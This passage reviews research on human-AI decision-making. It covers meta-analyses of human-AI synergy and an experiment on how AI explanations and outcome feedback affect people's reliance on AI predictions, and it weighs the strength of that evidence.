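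Synergy compares the performance of a human-AI pair with that of the better partner alone. When synergy is negative, the pair did worse than the better partner but may still have done better than the other. Synergy varied widely between experiments (I² = 97.7%).

Explanations made no significant difference to average synergy, which was −0.25 in conditions with explanations and −0.21 in those without. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to explanations and more to the type of task, the relative abilities of people and AI, and how to divide the work between them. Taken alone, their comparison is weak support for that advice, because the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in many ways. Haag's comparison is more convincing because it was between people with and without explanations in the same experiments, and it also found little benefit.

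Relative ability mattered much more. Average synergy was 0.46 when people were better than the AI and −0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same design for several tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

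They think that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to follow the AI. If so, an explanation may be most useful to someone who barely needs the AI. A person who can hardly tell a fake review from a real one may also be unable to tell a good reason for calling a review fake from a bad one.

Most of these experiments predate the wide use of chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), an update by the same team published in *AutoAnalysis* in October, covers only generative AI. AI agents searched for studies, read them and extracted the data, and the analysis will add new studies as they appear. It includes 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the results include the AI's performance alone, so the second figure, which measures synergy,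 is much less certain than the total number of results suggests.

This time, people improved more over working alone when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). This need not contradict the earlier results, because the comparison is with people who had no AI, so the improvement includes the benefit of the AI's answers. The AIs that gave explanations may have been better, or their users may have had tasks that suited AI help. Vaccaro and colleagues also tested many features of the studies without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat the finding as a hypothesis for future experiments.

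### Learning from outcomes

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) think these averages are too pessimistic because most experiments gave people no chance to learn. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. In a typical study, people judged about 30 cases in a single session, without practice. Only 10 of the 74 papers included outcome feedback, which means telling people the right answer after they have decided.

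Feedback could make explanations more useful. A dermatologist who saw the true diagnosis after each case could gradually learn how often stray highlights accompany errors. Without feedback, the dermatologist would have to guess how to interpret them.

Berger and colleagues found the following average synergy, with 95% intervals:

| | No outcome feedback | Outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
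| Conditions with explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

When people had explanations, the estimated difference between having feedback and not having it was 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. This fits the idea that explanations help mainly when people can learn from results, but the evidence is thin. The estimate for explanations with feedback, 0.30, has an interval that includes zero and is based on only 24 results, compared with 148 for explanations without feedback.

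Berger and colleagues list only four papers that combined explanations with feedback. One was Bansal and colleagues' experiment, in which people and the AI performed about equally well, which makes synergy easier to achieve than when the AI is much better. Synergy appeared on the beer reviews even without explanations, so positive synergy in such a study doesn't show that explanations produced it.

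Berger and colleagues adjusted for other features of the studies, one at a time, and the direction of the results stayed the same. But with so few papers, these adjustments can't rule out other explanations. None of the 74 studies compared people who received feedback with otherwise similar people who didn't. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlational and call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

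*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024), which reports an experiment outside that set, had already done so. In the experiment, 1,511 people predicted how likely couples who had met at a speed-dating event were to want a second date, then saw an AI's predictions and could revise their own. The researchers randomly assigned people to see no explanation, a chart of which factors influenced the AI's predictions in general, or a chart of which factors influenced its prediction for that couple. Half of the groups also learned after each revised prediction whether the couple had wanted a second date.

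Ahn and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the AI:

weight of advice = (final prediction − first prediction) / (AI's prediction − first prediction)

Someone who first estimates 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 80% and settles on 60% has moved halfway to the AI's estimate, which gives a weight of advice of 0.5. The researchers call weight of advice behavioural trust, but it measures reliance. Feedback raised it by about 0.3 standard deviations in each of two experiments. The effects of explanations were smaller, from 0.09 to 0.15 standard deviations, and only one of the four was statistically significant.

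Explanations probably raised reliance slightly in Ahn and colleagues' two experiments, by about half as much as feedback did. The researchers conclude that explanations did not robustly increase trust, but all four estimates were positive, and pooling the two experiments for explanations of individual predictions gives an increase of about 0.14 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.24). The result depended somewhat on which predictions the researchers excluded for being too close to the AI's.

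Feedback significantly reduced people's errors in one experiment but not in the other, and explanations had no significant effect in either. Explanations also didn't help significantly more when people had feedback, although they should have if Berger and colleagues were right. The most direct evidence on their hypothesis therefore counts against it.

This evidence doesn't settle the matter, because people had only two practice cases and ten scored ones to learn from. The AI was right about 79% of the time. Such an AI has about a 14% chance of getting six or fewer right in ten randomly chosen cases, so even a careful person could easily misjudge it. Learning which explanations accompany errors would take longer still, since the AI makes only about two errors in ten cases.

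Feedback also made people's reactions more extreme. The share of revised predictions that went past the AI's rose from 8.5% to 21.3%, and the share that moved away from the AI's rose from 3.2% to 6.6%. People who had followed the AI and then found its prediction was worse than their own first guess tended to go against it afterwards. This was often an overreaction, since an AI that is right 79% of the time will sometimes be wrong.

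Everyone in the experiment used the same AI, which predicted better than people did, so relying on it more was reasonable on average. But the experiment can't show whether feedback would have made people rely less on a bad AI. Researchers could test that by varying the AI's accuracy as well as the feedback, and by giving people several hundred cases instead of ten.

Feedback is also harder to provide at work than in an experiment. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a refused applicant would have. But the bank can combine the results of thousands of past loans and tell its officers how often the score was wrong when it came with a particular reason. An officer would then have far more feedback than one person could collect, including on the unusual cases where an explanation is most likely to matter.
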